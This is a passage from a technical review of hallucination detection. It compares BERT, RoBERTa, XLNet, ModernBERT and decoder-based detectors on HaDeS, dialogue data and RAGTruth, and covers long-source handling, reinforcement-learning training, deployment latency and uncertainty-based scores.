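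In an article about the British television series *Haunted Homes*, replacements changed the psychic Mia Dolan to the writer Richard Hillier, the ghost hunter David Vee to the ghostwriter Andrew Scott Smith, and two nights in a haunted house to a weekend. In each HaDeS example, the classifier judges only one of the replaced words or phrases, so the surrounding text often contains other replacements.

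Annotators saw the original passage and judged whether the marked replacement was a hallucination. Some replacements are not hallucinations, because BERT can pick a synonym or another word that happens to be correct.

Liu and colleagues labelled HaDeS in 14 rounds because labelling the whole pool would have cost too much and a random sample could have contained far more of one label than the other. In each round they retrained a BERT detector on the labels so far and used it to choose the next batch. The batches grew from about 200 passages to about 4,000. Annotators made 71,226 judgements on 12,719 passages, about 5.6 per passage. They reached a consensus on 10,954, and their chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.87. Liu and colleagues dropped the other 1,765 passages, so HaDeS leaves out the cases that people found hardest to judge.

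One BERT model generated the replacements in HaDeS, and another selected which of them to label. If the second model tended to select cases that were difficult for it, HaDeS may be slightly harder for BERT than for RoBERTa or XLNet.

### A verdict on a marked span

Liu and colleagues supply the position of the marked words in each HaDeS passage, so a detector only has to decide whether those words are hallucinated, not search for errors. In the biography with the impossible funeral date, for example, the data file marks "funeral", the word at position 69.

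Judging a marked span is much easier than finding errors in a whole text. With the full passage visible, BERT wrongly flags 29% of the correct spans and misses 27% of the hallucinated ones. If it had the same error rates on every word of a 100-word passage with two hallucinated words, it would flag about 28 correct words and one or two hallucinated ones, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. Words that BERT never replaced are probably easier to judge, which would make the share of correct flags higher. Even so, accuracy on HaDeS can't be compared with the span-F1 of a detector that has to find the errors itself.

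### Scores on HaDeS

Liu and colleagues used 8,754 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 for testing. They trained large versions of the three encoders and also GPT-2, a decoder. The table includes AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct span. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Visible text | Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 for hallucinated spans |
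|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passage | BERT | 71.9% | 78.6% | 70.9% |
| Full passage | RoBERTa | 72.8% | 78.7% | 71.1% |
| Full passage | XLNet | 72.3% | 78.9% | 68.4% |
| Preceding text only | GPT-2 | 71.6% | 77.7% | 68.4% |
| Preceding text only | BERT | 71.0% | 78.8% | 67.8% |
| Preceding text only | RoBERTa | 70.7% | 77.1% | 67.6% |
| Preceding text only | XLNet | 70.1% | 76.6% | 66.0% |

Judging by the published recall and accuracy, about 47% of the test spans are hallucinated. Calling every span correct would therefore give 53% accuracy, and flagging every span as hallucinated would give an F1 of 64%.

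No encoder is clearly the best. With the full passage, RoBERTa classifies 11 more of the 1,200 test cases correctly than BERT, a difference of about 0.9 points, and each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The ranking also depends on the measure. XLNet has the highest AUC with the full passage but the lowest F1, because it flags fewer spans than the others. Its precision is 74% and its recall is 64%, and a lower threshold would probably bring its F1 closer to theirs.

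Recall differs about as much between two BERT detectors from Liu and colleagues as it does among BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The detector they released finds 60% of the hallucinations in the validation set, while the one they report in their results finds 73% of those in the test set. The two detectors' accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

The tie is also limited evidence because Liu and colleagues froze the encoders and trained only the output layer. They recommend a learning rate of 10⁻³ for that layer, 100 times the rate in the LettuceDetect recipes. The tie suggests that the three pretraining methods put about equally useful information into the vectors of the marked words, but it doesn't show which encoder would do best if its weights were trained too.

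### How much context helps

RoBERTa and XLNet gain about two points of accuracy when also given the text after the marked span. BERT gains one point, but its AUC falls slightly. Later words help less than examples like the funeral might suggest, perhaps because a frozen encoder can't learn to detect contradictions. GPT-2 does best of the models when given only the preceding text, which fits its pretraining, but it beats BERT by only seven test cases.

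The amount of context matters more than the side it comes from. Liu and colleagues cut the passages to windows of 5 to 160 tokens around the marked span and tested BERT on each size. Its performance rose quickly up to about 80 tokens and then levelled off. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, warn that a HaDeS detector may therefore do worse on short texts. This could include a one-sentence chatbot reply, unless the detector also sees the conversation before it.

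### The dialogue study

Das and colleagues used OpenDialKG, a collection of two-person conversations about films, music, sport and books. One person in each conversation could draw on facts from Freebase, a database that stores them as triples, such as (The Dark Knight, directed by, Christopher Nolan).

To see what real errors look like, they trained GPT-2 on these conversations and had people check 800 of its replies. Between 21% and 37% contained a hallucination, depending on how GPT-2 picked each next word. The most common error was a name similar to the right one but absent from the facts.

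Das and colleagues then created training data by swapping names in 77,430 human-written examples. For some errors, a search program ranked names from the whole database by how well their triples matched those of the correct name, and took the best or worst match. For others, it chose only among items directly linked to the correct name. They fully fine-tuned base-size encoders to predict BILOU tags, which mark span boundaries, using a quarter of the data for training and splitting the rest between validation and testing.

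The examples in the table below replace "Christopher Nolan" in a reply that names the director of *The Dark Knight*. The scores are token-level F1, and each row has its own training and test data.

| Replacement | Example | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name of the same type | Steven Spielberg | 64.1% | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Dissimilar name of the same type | Joe Biden | 71.1% | 70.6% | 72.1% |
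| Name of a related type | Warner Bros. | 80.7% | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| Closely linked item | The Dark Knight Rises | 75.3% | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| Loosely linked item | United States of America | 83.3% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Linked item from earlier in the conversation | Batman Begins | 74.8% | 82.7% | 79.4% |

The examples from Das and colleagues suggest that scores are higher in the last three rows because the wrong names there couldn't be directors at all. This is simpler than their own explanation, which credits the facts in the input. A film or a country can't direct a film, so a detector could reject "United States of America was the director" without reading any facts. The same goes for "Warner Bros." in the third row, where the encoders also score about 80% even though the name isn't linked to the correct one. All three encoders do worst on Spielberg, whom a detector can reject only if it knows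 who directed this particular film. Errors are slightly rarer in the "Batman Begins" data (13% of replies) than in the Spielberg data (16%), so rarity doesn't explain the difference. Training the same encoders without the facts would show how much they use them.

Das and colleagues also mixed the error types in four proportions, one of which imitates GPT-2's real replies.

| Mixture | Replies with an error | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
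|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like GPT-2's replies | 27.5% | 60.0% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| All types equally common | 50.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
| More swaps with linked items | 59.4% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| More swaps with unlinked names | 62.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

BERT comes last on all four mixtures, between 2.6 and 7.7 points behind the best encoder. Most of the gap is in precision. On the equal mixture, 58% of the tokens BERT flags are hallucinated, compared with 69% for RoBERTa and 66% for XLNet, while recall is similar for all three. RoBERTa and XLNet are never more than two points apart. So with full fine-tuning, there is some evidence that BERT is weaker, but not enough evidence to choose between RoBERTa and XLNet.

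BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all score lowest on the most realistic mixture. Names like "Steven Spielberg" make up 45% of the errors in that mixture, compared with 12.5% in the equal mixture. Errors are also rarer in the realistic mixture, which by itself lowers F1.

Das and colleagues ran a final test on 500 examples that people had checked. XLNet reached a token-level F1 of 85.7%, compared with 68.2% for an earlier detector built on RoBERTa-large and trained on simpler swaps. The score combines 300 examples from the artificially altered data with 200 from GPT-2, so it does not show how well XLNet finds GPT-2's own errors.

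The classifiers for whole replies transferred less well. On FaithDial, a benchmark with other kinds of hallucination, the best one had an F1 of 71.4%, while RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, reached 81.6%.

### What an encoder can know without a source

A reference-free detector has roughly three kinds of clue, all from what the encoder learned in pretraining or from the text itself.

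World knowledge is the most direct help an encoder gets from pretraining. If its training text mentioned a person many times, it may give a wrong birthplace a different vector from the right one. Results on HaDeS probably exaggerate this benefit, because BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were all pretrained on text that included English Wikipedia and may have contained the original versions of many HaDeS passages. A detector has no such advantage on a company's internal documents or a little-known person. It also lacks information about events after its pretraining text was collected, so BERT, released in 2018, has no record of who won a Nobel Prize in 2023 unless someone trains it further.

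The second clue is contradiction within the text. In the original version of the HaDeS article on the Latvian athlete Ieva Zunda, she finished fifth in her heat and missed a place in the second round. In the altered version, she finishes third and misses a place in the first round. A detector can catch the changed round because she is already running in the first round in the previous sentence, but nothing in the passage makes third place less likely than fifth. Annotators could check both changes against the original, so some HaDeS labels depend on information that a detector can't get from the passage. A detector therefore can't reach perfect accuracy, although nobody has measured how close it could get.

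The third clue is odd wording. In the *Haunted Homes* passage, BERT changed "his lack of confidence presenting" to "his lack of confidence level". A masked language model should assign this phrase a low probability, but how fluent a phrase is doesn't establish whether it is true. Current generators rarely write phrases like this one, so the clue is probably less useful on their output than on HaDeS.

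HaDeS doesn't label which clue each example requires, so its scores can't be broken down by the three clues. The gain from longer context shows that the detector uses more than the marked word and its neighbours. But a longer passage also makes the topic clearer, which makes surprising words easier to identify, so the gain doesn't prove that the detector finds contradictions.

### Falsehood or traces of BERT

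HaDeS detectors may learn to recognise BERT's replacements rather than falsehood. Encoders can learn to spot replaced words, and *ELECTRA* (2020) uses this as its pretraining task. A small masked-word model fills gaps in a text, and the main model learns to decide whether each token is original or replaced.

In its simple form, the objection fails because the marked span in HaDeS is a replacement in both classes, so recognising that BERT wrote it doesn't reveal the label. The surrounding passage may also contain other replacements under either label. ELECTRA's labels instead separate replaced tokens from original ones, and a replacement counts as original only if it is the same word. A synonym would count as replaced in ELECTRA, but HaDeS annotators could label it "not hallucinated".

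The scores also show no sign that BERT has an advantage in judging text that BERT wrote. This is weaker evidence, because all the encoders could be using the same traces.

A subtler version of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the labels are related to the type of word that BERT replaced. Herrlein, Hung and Glavaš (2024), in *anHalten*, report that 74.0% of the marked spans with adjectives and 62.4% of those with nouns are hallucinations, but only 37.2% of those with verbs. A rule that ignores the passage's meaning and simply flags nouns and adjectives and accepts verbs would be right about 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the word type. The simple feature-based classifiers in the HaDeS paper also reach 62% to 64%. An encoder's accuracy of 72% looks less impressive against this rule than against the 53% for calling every span correct.

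Herrlein and colleagues tested for this shortcut with a German translation of HaDeS. They balanced the labels within each word type and gave a detector built on the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa only the text before the marked span.

| Word type | Examples | Accuracy | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 62 | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| Nouns | 292 | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Verbs | 222 | 52.2% | 15.7% |

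Guessing would be right half the time, and the detector does little better on verbs. It accepts nearly every replaced verb, as it would if it had learned that such replacements are usually harmless. Weighted by the number of examples, its accuracy across the three types is about 57%, compared with 64% on the full German set after training only on English. Some of the weakness comes from the change of language, so a detector working in English would probably do better on balanced data. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the accuracy on HaDeS comes from which words BERT replaced, not from whether the result is true.

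The most direct check would be to train the classifiers on BERT's replacements and test them on errors that another model made. *HalluPeer* includes a similar test, but it can't settle the question for HaDeS because its errors came from decoders following detailed instructions, while those in HaDeS came from BERT only filling gaps.

### Later results and newer encoders

Liu and colleagues didn't publish the labels for their test set, so other researchers can't calculate comparable scores on it. Herrlein and colleagues used the validation set instead. They also kept the encoders' original weights fixed and trained adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into the encoder. Unlike an output layer, adapters can change how information moves through the encoder, but training them is not full fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues' 2024 survey repeats the original HaDeS scores and adds no new ones.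 The dialogue study is therefore the better guide to how the three encoders compare after full fine-tuning, even though its detectors had facts to check against.

Newer encoders have since replaced all three in many detectors. XLM-RoBERTa became a common choice for multilingual work. For example, Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on hard labels for Mu-SHROOM (*LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The first LettuceDetect models use ModernBERT, and the multilingual LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base from 2026 uses mmBERT. Min and colleagues use decoders instead of encoders.

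One reason for the change is input length. Four turns of conversation and a few facts usually fit within BERT's 512-token limit, but a set of retrieved documents often doesn't.

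## Checking answers against long source documents

The source, question and answer together have to fit within the 512 tokens that BERT and RoBERTa accept. BERT learns a separate vector for each of the 512 positions, so it has none for later positions. *LettuceDetect* reports that RAGTruth's inputs have a median of 741 tokens and a maximum of 2,632, so most of them would not fit in a 512-token encoder.

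Cutting the source can cause two kinds of error. If the cut removes a museum's opening date, a detector may flag the correct year as unsupported, or it may accept a wrong year because nothing in the remaining text contradicts it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) still shortens every source to 400 words to fit the 512-token encoder it uses for one of its signals.

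### Choosing a passage or splitting the source

Kobus and colleagues gave their encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, only the most relevant passage. They split English Wikipedia into 21 million overlapping passages of 312 tokens, retrieved the 25 best matches for each question, and ranked them with a second model. With the top passage in the input, IoU averaged 0.49 over four languages, compared with 0.39 for an encoder without any source. The gains ranged from 0.05 in French to 0.15 in German. But an answer may draw on several passages. When the same team prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts long inputs, they included every passage that seemed relevant, typically four to six per question and sometimes as many as 23.

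A detector can also read the whole source in pieces. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024), in *Luna*, split it into windows of 512 tokens, each with the question, the complete answer and a different part of the source. Their encoder, a version of DeBERTa with 440 million parameters, estimates how well each window supports each answer token. The token's final score is the highest of these estimates:

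$$p_j = \max_i p_j^{(i)}, \qquad P_H = 1 - \min_j p_j.$$

Here $p_j^{(i)}$ is the support for token *j* in window *i*. The probability that the answer contains a hallucination, $P_H$, depends on the token with the least support. The table applies this to an example from Belyi and colleagues, with invented probabilities.

| Part of the answer | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
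| Washington, D.C., the capital of the US, | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| was founded in 1791 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

No single window supports the whole answer, so a detector that checked the whole answer against each window would wrongly flag it as hallucinated. Luna gives the answer a hallucination probability of only 0.10.

Taking the maximum also has drawbacks. Every extra window is another chance for an unsupported phrase to get a high score by mistake, and no window can confirm a total if the figures that add up to it are in different windows. On questions about legal contracts, Belyi and colleagues found that Luna's performance was 13% lower for sources of 5,000 to 16,000 tokens than for shorter ones, and 32% lower for sources above 16,000 tokens, though that last group had only 78 examples. The performance of a version that judged whole answers fell by 21% and 44% for the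 same two groups.

### How ModernBERT reads 8,192 tokens

ModernBERT can read most sources of moderate length in one piece. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) changed how the encoder represents positions and how many tokens each layer compares.

When self-attention compares two tokens, it multiplies a query vector **q** from one with a key vector **k** from the other. Rotary position embeddings first rotate each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. For one pair of coordinates and tokens at positions *m* and *n*,

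$$(R_{m\theta}\,\mathbf{q})^\top (R_{n\theta}\,\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,\mathbf{k},$$

where $R_a$ is a rotation by the angle *a*. The result depends only on the distance between the tokens, so the model needs no table of positions. Each pair of coordinates rotates at its own speed $\theta$. For most of pretraining (1.7 trillion tokens), Warner's team used sequences of 1,024 tokens. They then slowed the rotation in some layers, which makes long distances easier to represent, and trained on another 300 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192.

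Long inputs also require much more computation. With ordinary self-attention, an input 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons between tokens. At 8,192 tokens, that is 67 million per layer. ModernBERT makes all these comparisons only in every third layer. In the other layers, each token attends only to a 128-token window around it, which takes about one million comparisons per layer. This cuts the total by nearly two-thirds. However, a detector built on ModernBERT can directly compare a year in the answer with a year in a distant passage only in the layers with full attention.

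The table shows how many tokens per second four large encoders processed on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. GTE-en-MLM is another encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens.

| Encoder | Inputs of 512 tokens | Inputs of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 54,400 | too long |
| RoBERTa-large | 42,000 | too long |
| GTE-en-MLM-large | 38,700 | 16,200 |
| ModernBERT-large | 52,300 | 46,800 |

At these speeds, ModernBERT-large takes about 10 milliseconds to process a short input and 175 to process a long one. Memory use also grows with length, so the card can hold 770 short inputs at once but only 48 long ones.

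An encoder that accepts long inputs doesn't necessarily use them well. When Warner and colleagues tested models on retrieving long documents, ModernBERT-base scored 27.4 and GTE-en-MLM-base scored 34.3. After both were trained on long documents, they scored 44.0 and 44.4. The first LettuceDetect models had no comparable training as detectors, because the longest input in their training data, RAGTruth, fills less than a third of ModernBERT's context window.

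### Evidence thousands of tokens away

Many documents are longer than 8,192 tokens. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that contracts often have 15,000 to 30,000 tokens, and describes extending an encoder to 32,000. The researchers first tried ordinary masked-word training on long documents, but it made the encoder worse at using distant text. Afterwards, the encoder predicted words poorly if the evidence for them was more than about 1,000 tokens away. Most hidden words can be guessed from their neighbours, so the training did little to teach the encoder to use text further away.

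They then hid words in the second half of a document that also appeared in the first half, so the encoder had to find the earlier mention. They also penalized changes to the weights that mattered most in the original model. The new encoder could reliably use evidence up to about 2,000 tokens away, but it still performed poorly beyond 4,000.

Liu and colleagues tested the finished detector on 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports that averaged 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted errors into half of the answers. An 8,000-token detector, which had to truncate 95% of the inputs, had a recall of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.10. The 32,000-token detector had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.50. Reading the whole document clearly works better than truncating it, but the 32,000-token detector still missed almost half of the hallucinations. The encoder's weakness beyond 4,000 tokens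 is a likely reason.

The extension may also make detection worse on short sources. On RAGTruth, the new detector had a token-level F1 of 53.4%, compared with 61.6% for the larger LettuceDetect model. Liu's group calls the two detectors comparable, which is fair for response-level F1 (77.0% and 79.2%) but not for locating errors. Part of the gap may be due to model size, since their encoder has 22 layers, like ModernBERT-base, and LettuceDetect's ModernBERT-large has 28.

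A detector's accuracy can fall long before its context window is full. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that every detector it compared by source length lost 0.09 to 0.23 in F1 on sources longer than 5,000 characters, or a little over 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues saw a similar but less regular decline within RAGTruth with decoder-based detectors. Longer sources may also come with harder questions, so length may not be the only cause.

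### Results on RAGTruth

RAGTruth's sources are fairly short, but far more detectors have published scores on it than on any long-document test. The table combines results from *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and colleagues, and Dong and colleagues, including some first reported in earlier papers.

| Detector | Kind of model | Response-level F1 | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Decoder, prompted | 63.4% | 28.3% |
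| Luna | Encoder, 440 million parameters | 65.4% | – |
| Llama-2-13B | Decoder, fine-tuned | 78.7% | 52.7% |
| LettuceDetect-large | Encoder, 396 million | 79.2% | 58.9% |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Decoder, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 57.4% |
| RAG-HAT | Decoder, 8 billion, fine-tuned | 83.9% | – |
| SOPO-4B | Decoder, fine-tuned | 84.8% | 63.3% |

The papers used different scoring programs and different ways of choosing thresholds, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The 14-point gap between Luna and LettuceDetect-large is also hard to interpret, because Luna was trained on other question-answering data, with labels from GPT-4-turbo, and not on RAGTruth's annotations.

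RAG-HAT is a version of Llama 3 trained to detect and describe hallucinations. Its final training stage used pairs of better and worse outputs. It leads LettuceDetect-large by almost five points at identifying faulty answers, but has about 20 times as many parameters. Nobody has reported its span-F1, which measures how well a model locates the errors, and a model that does better on one measure doesn't always do better on the other. For example, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B is better than LettuceDetect-large at identifying faulty answers but slightly worse at locating the errors.

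The GPT-4 result comes from the original RAGTruth study and is weak evidence of how well large models do now. Dong's group tested two newer OpenAI models, asking them to reason step by step before listing the hallucinated spans. GPT-5 had a span-F1 of 42.9% and o3 had 51.8%. Both found more of the hallucinated text than LettuceDetect-large did, but they also marked much more correct text as hallucinated. Both are 2025 models, and stronger ones have come out since.

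| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |

Some of this difference probably comes from annotation conventions. A fine-tuned detector is trained on thousands of examples of where RAGTruth's annotators start and end a span and what they leave unmarked, while a prompted model is given only a short description. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 44.2%, slightly more than GPT-5, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily match these labels better. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 is worse at checking facts against a document.

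Prompted models can also apply the wrong criterion for the task. Kovács's group tested Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, on programming answers. It often marked correct new code as fabricated because the code did not appear in the source. A prompt written for the task raised its precision only from 0.11 to 0.13.

### Encoders and generative detectors trained on the same data

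Kovács and colleagues trained an encoder and two decoders on the same 145,250 examples. The encoder is LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base, with 307 million parameters. The decoders are Qwen3.5-2B, with two billion, and LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with eight billion, of which about one billion are active for each token. The table gives each model's span-F1 by source type.

| Source | mmBERT encoder | Qwen-2B | LFM-8B |
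|---|---|---|---|
| All test data | 0.642 | 0.689 | 0.650 |
| Code | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.507 |
| Tool output | 0.588 | 0.719 | 0.692 |
| Research papers | 0.579 | 0.749 | 0.670 |
| Software documentation | 0.751 | 0.866 | 0.804 |
| Wikipedia | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.789 |
| PsiloQA | 0.714 | 0.732 | 0.714 |
| RAGTruth | 0.528 | 0.574 | 0.557 |

Qwen-2B scores higher than the encoder on every source, by between 2 and 17 points. It has more than six times as many parameters and a context window of 32,768 tokens, compared with the encoder's 8,192. The longer window should help mainly with code, tool output and structured documents. It can't explain the gain on RAGTruth, where every input fits into both models' windows, and it probably isn't the main reason for the 17-point gain on research papers, where the source is only five retrieved passages.

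On code, Qwen-2B has higher recall than the encoder (0.61 versus 0.43) and about the same precision. Part of the gap may therefore come from an encoder threshold that is too high for code. The training data also differed slightly, because for code the decoders also learned to write a short explanation of each error, which a token classifier can't do.

Qwen-2B may have another advantage because a larger Qwen model wrote the correct answers and inserted the errors in the tool output, papers, documentation and Wikipedia examples. A detector from the same family could find it easier to recognise what that model changed. Qwen-2B gains most on these four sources, between 11 and 17 points. LFM-8B, from a different company, gains 5 to 10 points on them, so decoders seem to have some advantage there that a shared model family doesn't explain. But LFM-8B only ties with the encoder on code and PsiloQA,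 despite its size.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. Kobus and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same synthetic data as XLM-RoBERTa, and it reached an average IoU of 0.54, five points above the encoder. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) compares a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LettuceDetect-large on RAGTruth. Llama's span-F1 was higher on summaries (47.6% against 44.6%) but far lower on question answering (39.8% against 64.4%). It trained for one epoch on about half as much data as LettuceDetect-large, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap on question answering. The four-billion-parameter decoder that Dong's group fine-tuned with ordinary supervised training scored 58.7% over all three tasks, almost the same as LettuceDetect-large.

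None of these studies compares an encoder and a decoder of the same size. In Weller's matched pairs, encoders did better at classification, so the decoders' gains here probably come from their size and more extensive pretraining rather than from reading left to right. This distinction may not matter much to developers, because the strongest small pretrained models today are decoders.

### Evidence alignment and reinforcement learning

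A token classifier marks "1987" but doesn't point to the "1978" in the source. Yamada and Arase designed a detector that does both. It hides one answer token at a time and compares the encoder's vector for the gap, $\mathbf{m}_t$, with the vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ of every source token:

$$c_t = \max_i \cos(\mathbf{m}_t, \mathbf{d}_i).$$

If the source contains what belongs in the gap, $c_t$ should be high, and the best-matching source token is the evidence. A token counts as hallucinated if its $c_t$ is below 0.68. In a manual check of 588 supported words, the detector both accepted the word and pointed to the exact evidence or a relevant sentence in 77% of cases.

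The method detects invented additions far better than contradictions, with recall of 76% for evident baseless information and only 16% for evident conflicts. A contradiction usually has a close match in the source, which raises its score. In one case, a pharmacists' association had opposed certain laws, but the answer said it had urged them. The detector matched "urged" with "oppose" at 0.787 and accepted it. Overall, the method's span-F1 was 54.8% on question answering and 40.3% on summaries, below LettuceDetect-large's. The detector also rereads the whole input for every answer token, so a 100-token answer takes 100 passes.

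*CORTEX* relies on a similar idea but uses a language model's internal states. It measures how strongly the retrieved documents influence each answer token and treats weakly influenced tokens as unsupported. It also counts influence that arrives through earlier tokens, because otherwise the second half of a name could look unsupported when the first half had already determined it.

For generative detectors, researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. The detector makes several attempts at the same answer, each with some reasoning and a list of spans, and a program scores each attempt by its span-F1 against the human labels. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. In the standard method, GRPO, attempt *i* with reward $R_i$ gets the weight

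$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all eight attempts at a difficult answer score 0, all eight weights are 0 and the detector learns nothing from it. Short spans cause a different problem, because a small boundary error can change the reward sharply. The median span in RAGTruth has only five tokens, by the count in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*.

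Dong and colleagues developed SOPO, which gives the detector hints between attempts to help with difficult answers. Each hint points out the faulty step and asks a guiding question without revealing the labels, and each extra turn reduces the reward. In use, the detector works alone and makes a single attempt.

| Training of the same 4-billion-parameter decoder | Response-level F1 | Span-F1 |
|---|---|---|
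| Supervised only | 84.7% | 58.7% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 84.0% | 60.2% |
| Supervised, then SOPO | 84.8% | 63.3% |

Reinforcement learning made detectors better at locating errors but left their ability to detect faulty answers almost unchanged. SOPO's span-F1 averaged 3.9 points higher than GRPO's over ten test runs (95% interval 1.3 to 6.6). The runs all tested the same trained models, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. Reinforcement learning doesn't always beat a good encoder. RL4HS, an earlier detector with 14 billion parameters, has a span-F1 of 58.3% when Dong's group recalculates it by the usual pooled method, slightly less than LettuceDetect-large.

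A reward for exact spans also requires reliable span labels. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a small generator writes hallucinated answers to train the detector, but it can't reliably mark where its own errors are. The reward therefore depends only on whether the detector's yes-or-no verdict is right, so the detector gets no direct feedback on span boundaries.

### Speed and deployment

An encoder's main practical advantage is that it reads the input once and generates no text. LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 examples a second on a single GPU. *LettuceDetect* reports using an A100 for training but doesn't specify the GPU used for the timing. At RAGTruth's average input length of 801 tokens, this is about 24,000 to 48,000 tokens a second, in line with Warner's measurements for ModernBERT.

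Processing time rises with the length of the source. Liu's group timed their 32,000-token detector in batches of eight. They also tested an early exit, in which a small output layer uses the output of layer 16 to label the tokens and the remaining six layers are skipped.

| Input length | All 22 layers | Exit after layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 2.1 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 16,000 tokens | 32 ms | 24 ms |
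| 24,000 tokens | 63 ms | 47 ms |

The early exit lowered response-level F1 on the validation data from 95.5% to 92.8%. Exiting after layer 6 was about three times as fast as running all the layers but lowered F1 to 48.2%.

HaluGate, described in vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, combines three ModernBERT models to check answers before they reach the user. The first classifies whether a request needs fact-checking, so that creative requests, such as writing a poem, skip the check. The second, a token classifier like LettuceDetect, flags possible hallucinations in the answer. The third compares each flagged span with the source and labels it as contradicted, not mentioned or supported. HaluGate drops supported spans as false alarms.

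| Step | Median time | Time for the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to check | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extract the source text | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Mark hallucinated tokens | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explain each span | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

These times must be for fairly short sources. vLLM also reports that marking tokens alone takes about 125 ms with 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 ms with 16,000. Both are still short compared with the 5 to 30 seconds vLLM gives for writing an answer, or the 2 to 5 seconds for having GPT-4 check it.

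HaluGate's token classifier has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are false. The third model can remove false flags but can't recover anything that the classifier missed, and vLLM gives no F1 for the whole pipeline. An operator can set HaluGate to block a flagged answer, add a warning to it, attach the flagged spans as hidden data for other software, or only log them. Blocking withholds the answer even when the flag is false, while a warning lets the user check the marked words.

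Generative detectors are slower because they write out their reasoning. SOPO-4B produces about 750 tokens per answer, and the same decoder trained with GRPO produces 1,250. Dong's group reports an average latency of 254 ms for SOPO-4B with 32 requests running at once. To finish an answer in that time, the model would have to generate almost 3,000 tokens a second for each request, so the figure is more likely the total time divided by the number of answers. A single user would then wait longer than 254 ms.

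### When the source is wrong or incomplete

A grounded detector treats the source as correct. In an example from vLLM, a software tool returns that the Eiffel Tower was built from 1887 to 1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate should flag both figures. If the tool had returned 1950, HaluGate would accept that date in the answer and flag the true one. A longer context window or a better-trained detector wouldn't help, because the error is in the source.

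An incomplete source mostly causes false alarms. For example, an answer might correctly add that Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower when the tool's output doesn't mention it. HaluGate's third model should label this claim "not mentioned", which counts as less severe than a contradiction. The label means that the source doesn't settle the matter, so someone still has to look it up elsewhere. When a factual question comes with no source, HaluGate skips the detector and only marks the answer as unverified.

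How often this happens depends on the search system that supplies the source. Kobus's group translated questions from other languages into English and searched only English Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 1, their search scored 0.81 for English questions and 0.62 for French ones. They let Gemini fall back on its own knowledge when the passages were missing or contradictory. Small encoders have much less knowledge to fall back on, and Belyi's group says that Luna depends on a good search system for this reason.

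Retrieved documents can also disagree. Because Luna takes the highest support from any window, one outdated document is enough to make an outdated answer look supported, even if every other document contradicts the answer.

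## Comparison with uncertainty-based methods

When a question comes with no source, an encoder has nothing to check the answer against. Uncertainty-based methods need neither a source nor answers labelled for training. They assume the generator's probabilities are more spread out when the text is made up.

### Token probability and entropy

At each step, the generator gives every token in its vocabulary *V* a probability of coming next. The simplest score is the share of probability that went to tokens other than the one it wrote, $x_i$:

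$$u_i = 1 - P(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Many papers use $-\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ instead, which ranks tokens in the same order. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x_{<i}) \log P(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. It can be low even when the plain uncertainty is high, because generators often pick tokens partly at random. If one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, and the generator picks the unlikely one, the plain uncertainty is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, but the entropy is only about 0.20, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two tokens.

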